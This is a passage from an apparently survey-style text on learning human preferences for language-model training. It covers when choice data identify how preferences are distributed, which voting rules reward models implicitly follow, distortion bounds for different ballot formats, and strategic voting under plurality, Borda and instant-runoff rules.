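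Some restrictions have a rationale. If people differ only in their position on a left-right scale, each pair of options changes order at most once along the scale. Best choices then identify the distribution, but this assumption permits at most 7 rankings of four options and 37 of nine. It might suit an election fought over a single issue, but it would be strange in a study meant to find out how people's values go together.

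### Assuming that people weigh known features

Analysts more often restrict the formula for choices than the list of rankings. The simplest example is the Plackett-Luce model with one set of strengths for everybody, which can be identified from pairwise comparisons alone. When fitted to either of Fishburn's populations, it makes A and B equally strong, C and D equally strong, and A and B far stronger than C and D. It predicts that a quarter of people hold each of the four rankings, which fits the choices perfectly but is wrong about both populations. The model produces a unique answer because it assumes that people's views on A and B are unrelated to their views on C and D.

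*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a less restrictive model that lets people differ. Each response has known features, such as relevance or style, and each person has a weight for each feature. A response's utility to a person is the weighted sum of its features, and people choose according to the Plackett-Luce formula. Economists call this model a random-coefficient logit. The analyst wants to know how the weights are distributed across the population.

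One pairwise comparison per person is not enough for this. Suppose half the population has weights b and the other half has the opposite weights −b. If the difference in utility between two responses is z for the first half, it is −z for the second, and the share who choose the first response is

½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½

because σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to one. Every comparison comes out even, whatever b is. A population with passionate and opposite views looks the same as one with mild views, or as one in which everyone is guessing.

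Asking each person for the best of three responses can be enough to distinguish two populations whose pairwise comparisons are identical. This example again uses honesty against kindness and tradition against wealth, each treated as a feature that runs from 1 to −1. In population 1, half the people have weights (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). In population 2, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). All pairwise comparisons are tied in both populations. Each person then chooses among three responses, one that scores 1 on both features, one that scores −1 on both, and a neutral one that scores 0 on both. People in population 1 have a strong favourite, and only 12 per cent pick the neutral response. For people in population 2, the features cancel out, so a third pick it.

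This does not contradict Fishburn, because a response in this model can combine several features, while his four options are unrelated. A response can be both honest and traditional, and the model assumes that people judge the combination by adding up their views on its parts. None of Fishburn's options combines the contrast between A and B with the contrast between C and D.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from Fox and others (2012), needs several conditions. The features must vary freely in every direction around zero. People's weights must be unrelated to the responses they see, which random assignment of prompts can ensure, and the distribution of weights must not have very heavy tails. The linear formula is harder to defend for language models, whose useful features are numerous and mostly unknown, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave other formulas as an open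 question. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and does not show how many people a developer would need.

Their experiment simulated people of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite weights. Each person gave one answer, and an algorithm sorted people into types while training a language model for each type. When menus of three replaced pairs, accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 51.5 and 55.0 per cent to 58.4 per cent for both opposite types, but fell slightly for the third, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models given everyone's true type and more data reached between 71 and 77 per cent. The gains occurred where the theory predicts them, but they are modest. They also cannot be attributed to identification alone, because a choice from three is somewhat more informative than a choice from two even when everyone shares one scale.

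### Assuming a few groups of noisy rankers

A Plackett-Luce mixture needs no features. It assumes that the population consists of k groups, each with its own strengths, and that people within a group differ only by chance. The analyst wants to learn each group's size and strengths. This is harder than learning how many people give each ranking, and even full rankings can be insufficient, since the same set of rankings may divide into groups in more than one way.

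Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that full rankings of m options cannot identify k groups if m ≤ 2k − 1. To see why, suppose that within each group all the options except A are equally strong. Then only A's position in a ranking is informative, so m numbers, the probabilities of A taking each position, fully describe a group's rankings. Take 2k such groups with different strengths for A. If m is smaller than 2k, some weighted sum of their lists of m numbers must equal zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures that produce every ranking with the same probability. Zhao and colleagues showed how to choose the strengths so that k groups end up on each side.

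Two groups therefore need menus of at least four options, and the same paper proves that four is enough. With more groups, identification may fail only for rare combinations of strengths. Full rankings of eight options identify up to six groups in all but a negligible fraction of cases, and rankings of ten options identify up to 24. This result requires at least six options. Zhao and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of an Irish election found four voting blocs in rankings of only five candidates, where a different set of blocs might fit equally well.

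Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extended the limit to shorter answers. If people give top-l₁ rankings of the full menu and also rank or choose from smaller menus of up to l₂ options, the data cannot identify k groups when l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1. (Without smaller menus, l₂ counts as 1.) For two groups and at least four options, this settles whether each of the common formats can identify the groups.

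| Data | Can it identify two groups? |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | No |
| Best choices from the full menu and from all pairs | No |
| Best choices from all menus of two and three | No |
| Full rankings of all menus of three | No |
| Top-2 rankings of the full menu | No |
| Top-2 rankings of the full menu, and all pairs | Yes |
| Top-3 rankings of the full menu | Yes |
| Best choices from all menus of two, three and four | Yes |
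| Full rankings of all menus of four | Yes |

The eighth row seems to contradict Fishburn, whose populations also consist of two groups. Unlike the people in Fishburn's groups, however, people in a Plackett-Luce group make mistakes. If each group in Fishburn's example has strengths of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 for its first to fourth options, people choosing from A, C and D pick C 0.9 per cent of the time in population 1 and 4.6 per cent in population 2. The people most likely to pass over A are those who rank it second, and in population 2 those people prefer C to D.

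This solution therefore depends entirely on rare answers. If each option is a hundred times as strong as the next, instead of ten times, the shares fall to 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, and with no mistakes they are both zero. The analyst must also assume that mistakes follow the formula. If people pick C because they clicked the wrong box, their mistakes are unrelated to how they rate A, and the analyst would wrongly infer values from them. A full ranking would answer the same question without relying on mistakes, provided people fill in the lower ranks with care.

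### Adding responses that nobody ranked

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the limit of m ≤ 2k − 1 to language models. They first tested it on artificial data in which each response was a list of k integers and each group ranked responses by a different integer. They trained a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, to learn the groups from rankings of two to eight responses. With three or four groups, the model sorted people no better than chance when trained on pairwise comparisons, even 100,000 of them. Longer rankings improved its accuracy.

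Part of this failure arises simply because several groups may give the same short answer, so the answer is weak evidence of a person's group even when the groups are perfectly known. But this cannot explain the whole failure, and the model had evidently not learned the groups. If the integers are independent, an analyst who knew the three groups could place about 58 per cent of people correctly from one comparison each, well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

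Real data sets seldom have rankings as long as the limit requires, so Li and colleagues lengthen them by having the untrained base model write extra responses to each prompt. They place these at the bottom of every ranking, in no particular order. The Plackett-Luce formula then treats each originally ranked response as preferred to all the extra ones too.

This assumes that every group would dislike the extra responses more than anything already in the ranking. Li and colleagues checked this with scoring models trained on existing rankings. More than 81 per cent of the extra responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two, but by this measure nearly a fifth were ranked too low. Their proof that the method identifies the groups also assumes that no two extra responses have the same strength within any group.

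A deeper problem is that the proof relies on how often people rank one of the extra responses first, and the procedure collects no data on this because it always puts those responses last. It can't recover the missing information another way, because the base model has no information about the annotators and the extra responses go last whoever the annotator is. Two populations with the same original rankings will also have the same lengthened ones, so lengthening rankings of three in this way would still leave Fishburn's two populations indistinguishable.

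The method nonetheless performed well in tests. On rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, it matched 71 per cent of them to the right criterion, against about 27 per cent for mixtures fitted to pairs. It also predicted 75.0 per cent of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 70.7 per cent without the extra responses and 65.5 per cent with a single model for all criteria. The extra responses evidently help, perhaps because examples of poor answers stabilise training. This benefit is separate from identification, which would require people to rank the extra responses.

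### Linking answers from the same person

Fishburn's populations are indistinguishable only if the analyst does not know which answers came from the same person. If each person chooses between A and B and then between C and D, those who choose A also choose C in population 1 but D in population 2. Two pairwise comparisons linked by person are therefore enough to distinguish the populations, while unlinked best choices from all eleven menus are not.

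A full ranking is a set of choices known to come from one person. Splitting rankings into pairs and pooling everyone's pairs loses little when people share a scale, but here it discards the information that distinguishes the two populations. Recording who gave each answer avoids this. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes a related observation about ordinary choice data, which show how often people choose each option from each menu but not how each person's choices from different menus are related.

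The number of linked answers a developer needs depends on how complicated people's preferences are. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that, in the model with weighted features, a person's choice probabilities on varied pairs determine their weights, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of features. A realistic reward model could therefore require a very large number of questions per person. A developer who only wants to know whether two particular disagreements go together needs only two linked answers from each person.

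Choices between lotteries can replace linked answers if people treat risk consistently. Suppose the gap between A and B matters as much to everyone as the gap between C and D, and people choose between two lotteries: a coin toss between A and C, or one between B and D with slightly better odds of the good option. In population 2, each person gains on one outcome what they lose on the other, so everyone takes the second lottery for its better odds. In population 1, half the people prefer both A to B and C to D, so they choose the first. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, reviews the general theorem that choices among lotteries identify the distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. Lin shows that this still holds under one common departure from expected utility, in which people are especially averse to disappointment, but fails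 under another once there are four or more prizes.

### Disagreement, noise and indifference

An even split in a pairwise comparison may come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, from people who waver, or from people who do not care but have to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that these cases cannot be distinguished using anonymous forced choices. Uneven splits are also ambiguous. If 70 per cent choose A over B, 40 per cent may prefer A while nobody prefers B and the other 60 per cent choose at random.

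Asking the same person the same question twice distinguishes firm camps from wavering or indifference. If a population is evenly split between two firm camps, two people picked at random disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. If everyone is wavering or indifferent, people disagree with themselves as often as with others. Telling wavering from indifference requires an option to abstain or declare a tie. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated answers, and they assume that a person's second answer is a fresh draw. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would look more firmly committed than they are.

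A full ranking that allows no ties can hide indifference in the same way. Suppose half the people put A first and half put B first. Everyone is indifferent between C and D and tosses a coin for third place. A quarter of the people would give each of Fishburn's four rankings. A population with firm but evenly split views on C and D, unrelated to its views on A and B, would give the same rankings in the same proportions.

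## Voting theory on choosing well from top choices or rankings

A developer who cannot work out how a population divides must still release a model, just as a committee must pick a winner from whatever ballots it has. Voting theorists study how good an outcome one can guarantee from a given kind of ballot. Whether lower ranks improve that guarantee depends on what one assumes about the strength of people's preferences, which rankings don't record.

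### Nine voters and two winners

Suppose nine people rank three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The plurality rule elects the option with the most first places, which is A with 4, against 3 for B and 2 for C. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. It elects B with 12 points, against 8 for A and 7 for C. B also beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2 in pairwise votes.

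Five of the nine voters rank A last, so A would lose a pairwise vote against either rival. The top choices don't show this. If those five had all ranked A second, the top choices would be the same, but A would win the Borda count with 13 points and beat both rivals in pairwise votes.

### The voting rules inside reward models

Training a reward model on many people's answers combines their preferences, as an election does. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers who mean to stay neutral about how to combine them can still end up applying a particular voting rule.

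Suppose a developer collects the nine voters' best choices from A, B and C and fits the best-choice formula (a logit) to them. The best-fitting strengths reproduce the observed shares, so they are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2. With a fixed menu, this method always ranks the options by how many voters put them first, as plurality does.

If the developer instead splits the nine rankings into 27 pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An option's total number of wins is its Borda count. When every pair occurs equally often, options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores follow the Borda order. The Plackett-Luce formula for full rankings gives a third order.

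| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-choice formula, top choices | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Plackett-Luce, full rankings | 22% | 54% | 24% |

The percentages are each option's share of the total strength. A comes first, second or last depending on the method. Plackett-Luce puts it last because the five voters who dislike A pass over it at both steps of their rankings. If all the voters followed one Plackett-Luce model, the three methods would agree given enough data. The methods disagree here because A's supporters and opponents do not share one set of strengths.

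Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell first connected reward learning to the Borda count, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO. The paper assumes several types of annotator, each with its own utilities. With enough data, DPO's implied scores then order responses by a normalised Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to another drawn from the pool that supplied the training pairs.

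The order therefore depends on which responses the developer sampled. Among the nine voters, A leads C because it does better against B than C does, so C overtakes A if B makes up less than a fifth of the pool.

The Borda order can also favour a compromise that no one strongly prefers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons against each of the others, so DPO ranks it first.

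Reward models sometimes follow the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks each response by how many rivals it defeats. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved that reward models follow this rule when each pair has only one label, or when the developer replaces several labels with the majority label. With majority labels, the nine voters would produce the order B, C, A.

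With one label per pair, though, a response only has to win the recorded comparisons, which may not match the majority's view. If a different random voter labelled each pair, B would win both of its comparisons only 43 per cent of the time, and A would win both of its comparisons 20 per cent of the time.

### Distortion

To decide whether A or B is better for the nine voters, we need to know how much each person gains or loses. In 2006 Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed judging voting rules by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable social welfare (or cost) and what a rule achieves from limited ballots. The worst case covers all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 3 means its choice could have three times the social cost of the best option, or a third of the welfare.

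Without further assumptions, the distortion is unlimited. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, either might care a million times more than the other. Theorists usually make one of two assumptions to rule this out.

### Preferences as distances

The first assumption is that voters and options are points in a space, and that the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad the option is for that voter. Voters rank nearer options higher, and the voting rule uses only these rankings. The space can take almost any form, as long as a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

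Suppose again that one voter prefers A and the other prefers B, and the rule elects B. The first voter might be exactly at A, and the second halfway between the two options. If the distance between A and B is 1, the total cost is 0.5 if A wins and 1.5 if B wins, which is three times as much. Electing A could be equally bad if the voters' positions were mirrored, so no deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can guarantee a distortion below 3. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can achieve 3 from full rankings, for any number of voters and options.

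Plurality's distortion for m options is 2m − 1. With four options, an even split can leave the winner with only a quarter of the first places. The other three options might be close together, with their supporters right beside them and the winner's supporters halfway between them and the winner. If the winner is 2 units from the others, its average distance from voters is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75, while the average for each of the others is 0.25, a ratio of 7. Vote-splitting also let the short GPT-3.5 response beat three similar GPT-4 responses in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

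Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 2m/k − 1 from top-k rankings. If the ballots mention every option equally often, any winner appears on only k/m of them, and the remaining voters might all be far from it. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos later showed that 6m/k + 1 is achievable. The best achievable distortion is therefore roughly inversely proportional to k, but the bounds are too far apart to be much use for short ballots. When k is 2, the upper bound is 3m + 1, which is worse than plurality's guarantee.

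Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, settled the best possible distortion for top-2 rankings. It is 3.83 for four options, 4.12 for five, and m − 1 for m options when m is at least six.

| Ballot | Best distortion, 4 options | Best distortion, 9 options |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 7 | 17 |
| Top 2 | 3.83 | 8 |
| Top 3 | 3 | between 5 and 8 |
| Full ranking | 3 | 3 |

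With four options, the second rank provides most of the improvement. The third rank, which completes the ranking, lowers the distortion only from 3.83 to 3.

Pairwise comparisons do nearly as well as full rankings if they cover every pair. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, found a deterministic rule that uses only the share of voters who prefer each option to each other option. Its distortion is at most 3.83 for any number of options. They also used a case with 17 options to prove that no such rule can guarantee distortion below 3.18 for every number of options. With nine options, such a rule needs data on 36 pairs, but no single voter has to compare every pair.

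### Utilities that add up to one

The second assumption is that each voter has one unit of utility to divide among the options. Everyone then counts equally, but a voter may give nearly all of it to a favourite or spread it evenly.

Plurality's distortion is now at most m². Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them gives it at least 1/m of their one unit of utility, since a favourite cannot be worth less than the average option. The winner's average utility across all voters is therefore at least 1/m², and no option can average more than 1.

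Plurality is optimal up to a constant factor even among deterministic rules that use full rankings, as Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) note in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*. Suppose voters split evenly into m − 1 camps, each with its own favourite, and all of them put the one remaining option second. If the rule elects this common second choice, it might be worthless to everyone. If the rule elects one camp's favourite, that camp might be indifferent between all the options, while everyone else values the common second choice as much as their own favourite. The common second choice would then provide about m²/2 times as much welfare as the winner. Full rankings show that everyone puts the same option second, but not how much they value it.

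The Borda count has unlimited distortion under this assumption because it can elect an option that is nobody's favourite. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats this as a weakness of the framework, since few voting theorists would recommend plurality over Borda.

One can also calculate each possible winner's distortion for the nine voters. With distances, a formula from Sun and Zhu gives the distortion. With utilities that add up to one for each voter, one finds it by checking the extreme ways of dividing that total among the candidates.

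| Winner | Distances, top choices | Distances, full rankings | Utilities, top choices | Utilities, full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2.6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 3.33 | 9.25 | 8.5 |

If only the top choices are known, A is the safest winner under both assumptions. If preferences are distances, adding the lower ranks makes B the safest and A the riskiest. If utilities add up to one, A remains the safest even with full rankings, because the four A supporters who rank B second might get no utility from B.

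### Rules that use chance

A voting rule that sees only top choices can do much better if it uses chance. Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. If preferences are modelled as distances, its distortion is 3 − 2/n for n voters, as Frank (2026) recounts in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*. This is slightly better than the best deterministic rule for full rankings. Chance helps because no single option has to win every time. When two voters disagree about two options, a coin toss guarantees a distortion of at most 2 instead of 3.

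For a long time, full rankings seemed to add little to this. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu were the first to get below 3 by a fixed margin, with a rule whose distortion is at most 2.753. In 2026 Frank and Ye independently lowered this to 2.5, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) lowered it further. The current record is 2.1248, from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). No rule can get below 2.1126.

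For nine options, the best guarantee from top choices is 2.78 for rules that use a random draw, and full rankings reduce it by about a quarter. For deterministic rules, full rankings reduce the best guarantee from 17 to 3. Top choices with a random draw therefore provide most of the benefit that full rankings give a deterministic rule.

Cai and colleagues also found a rule that needs only best choices from menus of three. It gives each option a probability of winning. The probabilities are chosen so that if two options are drawn using them and any option is added as a challenger, a random voter will pick the challenger as the best of the three at most a third of the time. Ties between copies of the same option are broken at random.

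For the nine voters, the rule elects B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. Its distortion is at most 7/3, or about 2.33. Cai and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee less, even if voters fully rank every menu of three and the rule is given the frequency of each ranking. Asking people to order the two options they didn't choose would therefore not improve the guarantee. With pairwise comparisons, the guarantee cannot be below 3, so menus of three improve on menus of two.

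If utilities add up to one, lower ranks matter more to rules that use chance. Gkatzelis and colleagues report that the best distortion from top-k rankings grows as the larger of m/k and √m. That means order m for top choices and order √m for full rankings. Ranks beyond about the √m-th improve distortion by at most a constant factor.

Leaving an election to chance may be unacceptable, but a language model already picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time.

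### Distortion in language-model training

The results so far assume that people's rankings contain no errors. Gölz and colleagues instead assumed that people answer pairwise comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own utilities between 0 and 1. A person prefers x to y with probability

σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y))

where a larger β means more consistent answers (this is a different β from the one in DPO). If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

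(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because in this model, too, only the noise reveals how strong a preference is.

For example, take β = 5 and a menu of one response in Welsh and four in English. A fifth of users read only Welsh and get utility 1 from the Welsh response and 0 from the others. The remaining users get 0.1 from each English response and 0 from the Welsh one. Every response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so pairwise data cannot distinguish them. Yet the Welsh response has an average utility of 0.20, and each English response has 0.08.

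Asking readers to choose the best of all five responses would reveal the difference. The Welsh response would get 30 per cent of the choices and each English response 17.5 per cent, because the Welsh readers would almost always pick the Welsh response while the others would split their choices among the English ones. Vote-splitting leads to the right answer here, but it would work against the Welsh readers if there were four Welsh responses and one English one.

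Gölz and colleagues mention a simpler case from Caragiannis and Procaccia. If each person's utilities add up to one and each person votes for one option with probability equal to their utility for it, an option's expected number of votes equals its total utility, so with enough voters plurality selects the best option.

How close a training method gets to the lower bound depends on its voting rule. RLHF and DPO follow the Borda count. Their distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound above, or 6.4 for β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons, and it matches the lower bound. It keeps this guarantee when the trained model must stay close to the original model, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under the same constraint.

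### What the bounds mean for questionnaires

A designer can use distortion bounds to spot problems that more respondents would not solve. If a questionnaire asks only for favourites from a long menu and the option with the most votes wins, near-duplicates can split the vote however many people answer. Asking for second choices or pairwise comparisons, or using a voting rule that involves chance, would reduce this risk.

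The bounds also suggest asking people how strong their preferences are, not just asking them to rank more options. Shah cites results showing that a short, well-designed message about utilities can achieve lower distortion than a much longer ranked ballot. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proposes estimating preference strength by asking each person to repeat comparisons, which again works only if people answer afresh each time.

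A worst-case bound does not predict the typical loss, so *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) studies how to compute the best possible distortion for the actual ballots, as in the table for the nine voters.

Losses on real preferences can be much smaller than the bounds allow. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one pairwise comparison per person, and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Even in the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, and a method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. But a choice among four coffees may be easier than a choice among answers to a contested moral question.

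The designer must also decide which assumption about utilities fits the subject. Gölz and colleagues object that distances rule out some ordinary disagreements. If one person likes both x and y, and another likes x, the second person must be fairly close to y too. Yet a meat-eater may love both a salad and a steak, while a vegetarian loves only the salad. Cai and colleagues argue that a rule that does well in every possible space is unlikely to behave unreasonably, though they don't claim that the space is realistic.

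The bounds for full rankings also assume that people report their last rank as accurately as their first and don't vote tactically. If people fill in the lower ranks carelessly, the guarantee of 3 no longer holds, and a designer would need to know how careless they are before choosing a full ranking over a top-2 ballot. The bounds concern only total welfare, not who receives it, so they cannot distinguish Fishburn's two populations.

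## Strategic answers in theory, elections and reward learning

The guarantees of voting theory depend on honest answers, but a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who cares what a chatbot will tell other people can sometimes do the same.

### Why no format removes the incentive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem affects nearly every rule for ranked ballots. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, where voters may hold any ranking of the options and at least three options can win. Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite, or manipulable, meaning that in some situation a voter gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

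Gibbard also proved a version for any answer format, such as naming one option, grading all of them or dividing points among them. If at least three outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, some voter's best answer will depend on how the others answer, so that voter cannot be sure that reporting their true preferences is their best option. Neither top choices nor full rankings therefore remove the incentive to misreport.

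The theorems still allow some strategyproof rules. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, which means that honesty is always at least as good for a voter as any other answer. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the option named on it wins. A rule can also be strategyproof if people's preferences are restricted, for example to positions on a left-right scale.

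### Burying and compromising

The format changes which misreports are possible. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) distinguishes two kinds. Burying means ranking a strong rival below its sincere position to stop it from winning. Compromising means ranking an option above its sincere position to make it win, usually by abandoning a favourite that has no chance.

For an example of burying, suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. If everyone is honest, the Borda scores are 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. If the two B supporters put A last, A drops to 6, C rises to 2, and B wins with 7. With top-choice ballots, A wins by 3 to 2, and the two B supporters can do nothing more for B than name it.

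Compromising can work under plurality voting for the nine voters in the voting-theory examples. Four rank the candidates A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their first choice, A wins with four votes. If the two C supporters vote for B instead, B wins by 5 to 4, and they prefer B to A.

Each rule resists strategic voting in the example where the other is vulnerable to it. With honest Borda ballots, the nine voters elect B, and no group can get a result it prefers by changing its ballots. If the four A supporters ranked B last to hurt its chances, A would stay at 8 points, B would fall to 8, and C, their last choice, would win with 11.

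Burying does not work under instant-runoff voting (IRV), even though voters rank the candidates. In each round, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, and those ballots pass to their next choice. A ballot's lower ranks have no effect until every candidate above them is eliminated, so moving a rival down cannot help a candidate who is still in the race. The nine voters would elect B under IRV without anyone compromising, because C is eliminated first and its two ballots pass to B.

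### How often manipulation is possible

Green-Armytage estimated how often voters have such opportunities. In one set of simulations, 99 voters and three candidates had random positions in a four-dimensional space of issues, and voters preferred nearer candidates. An election counted as manipulable if the voters who preferred some candidate to the winner under honest voting could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

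| Rule | Ballot | Manipulable in any way | By burying alone | By compromising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Top choice | 21% | 0% | 20% |
| Borda count | Full ranking | 45% | 29% | 12% |
| Instant-runoff | Full ranking | 3% | 0% | 2% |

Borda and IRV both use full rankings but are at opposite ends of the table, so how a rule uses the lower ranks matters more than whether it collects them. More candidates create more opportunities for strategic voting. With six candidates, the shares rise to 74 per cent for plurality, 91 per cent for Borda and 19 per cent for IRV.

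In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman reached similar results with real preferences. They built 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 German surveys in which people rated politicians. About 23 per cent were manipulable under plurality, 38 per cent under Borda and 2 per cent under IRV.

They also varied the value of a second place from zero (plurality) to half a first place (equivalent to Borda). Each additional tenth of a point made about 3 per cent more of the elections manipulable. When everyone was honest, a higher value also made the rule more likely to pick the candidate with the highest total rating, from 90 per cent of elections under plurality to 95 per cent under Borda. IRV picked that candidate in 94 per cent, so among these rules it gave up little accuracy for its resistance to manipulation.

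These figures count opportunities, however small the gain to each voter. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki instead measured the size of the gain, as they explain in the *Journal of Politics* blog post *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* Using the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys, they calculated how much each could expect to gain from casting the best possible ballot instead of an honest one. When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically, the average gain was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap widened when predictions were less precise and strategic voting was more common.

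If voters had precise predictions and everyone else voted honestly, more of them could gain by voting strategically under IRV than under plurality, although each gained less. Under IRV, for example, a supporter of A may do better to rank B first if A and B are equally likely to reach the final round but only B could beat C there.

### How hard manipulation is

Burying is particularly risky for voters who don't know how others will vote. Suppose the two B supporters in the five-voter example know only that the other three prefer A to B. If all three rank A, B, C, burying A makes B win, as before. But if two of them rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B, burying A makes C, the B supporters' last choice, win by 6 points to 5. A, their second choice, would have won if they had ranked honestly.

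Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, model such situations as the set of ballots the other voters might have cast, given what the manipulator knows. A false ballot dominates the honest one if it never does worse against those possibilities and sometimes does better. In the example above, burying A does not dominate honesty. According to *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016), finding a dominating ballot is NP-hard for all the common rules except plurality and veto, which elects the option with the fewest last places. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

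Computational difficulty is weak protection against manipulation, though, because it concerns the hardest cases. Green-Armytage also tested a simple strategy in which everyone who prefers a challenger to the candidate who would win under honest voting ranks the challenger first and that candidate last. Across all eight rules in the study, this worked in 94 per cent of the manipulable elections in the spatial simulations. For IRV it worked in only 64 per cent, so IRV's few opportunities for manipulation are also harder to use.

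Making strategy difficult may not make people honest. In a laboratory experiment on IRV, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that complexity impeded strategic voting, but that voters tended to use a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely.

*Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) notes that voters may rank only a few options because they are indifferent or unsure about the rest. Voters can also leave options out strategically, and whether this helps them depends on how the rule scores the unranked options. Suppose the two B supporters in the five-voter example list only B.

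| Points for a ballot that lists only B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for B, 0 for each of the others | 6 | 7 | 0 | B |
| 2 for B, ½ for each of the others | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie of A and B |
| 1 for B, 0 for each of the others | 6 | 5 | 0 | A |

Under the first scoring method, leaving A out works as well as burying it and doesn't help C, so a short ballot makes the tactic safer. The last method removes this advantage by giving short ballots less weight, but it also penalises voters who honestly have no opinion about the lower ranks. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) describes research finding that short ballots make such problems harder to compute in some cases and easier in others.

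### How much harm it does

Manipulation can improve the result for most voters. When the two C supporters compromise, five of the nine voters get a winner they prefer. In *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) calculated how many voters can gain in large three-candidate elections, considering only stable outcomes, in which no group of voters could do better by changing its ballots again. Under both plurality and Borda, between half and two thirds of voters prefer the manipulated result to the honest one.

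The stability requirement rules out the burying in the five-voter example, which benefits only two of the five voters. It isn't stable because the three A supporters can bury B in return. A, the honest winner, then wins with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B, so everyone's true last choice comes within a point of winning. Demeze and colleagues also count only how many people gain, so a small gain for most voters could come with a disastrous loss for the rest.

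Preventing manipulation entirely can produce worse results than tolerating it. In the German elections, random dictatorship, which prevents manipulation, picked the candidate with the highest total rating only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for honest plurality voting.

### Annotators who want to influence a model

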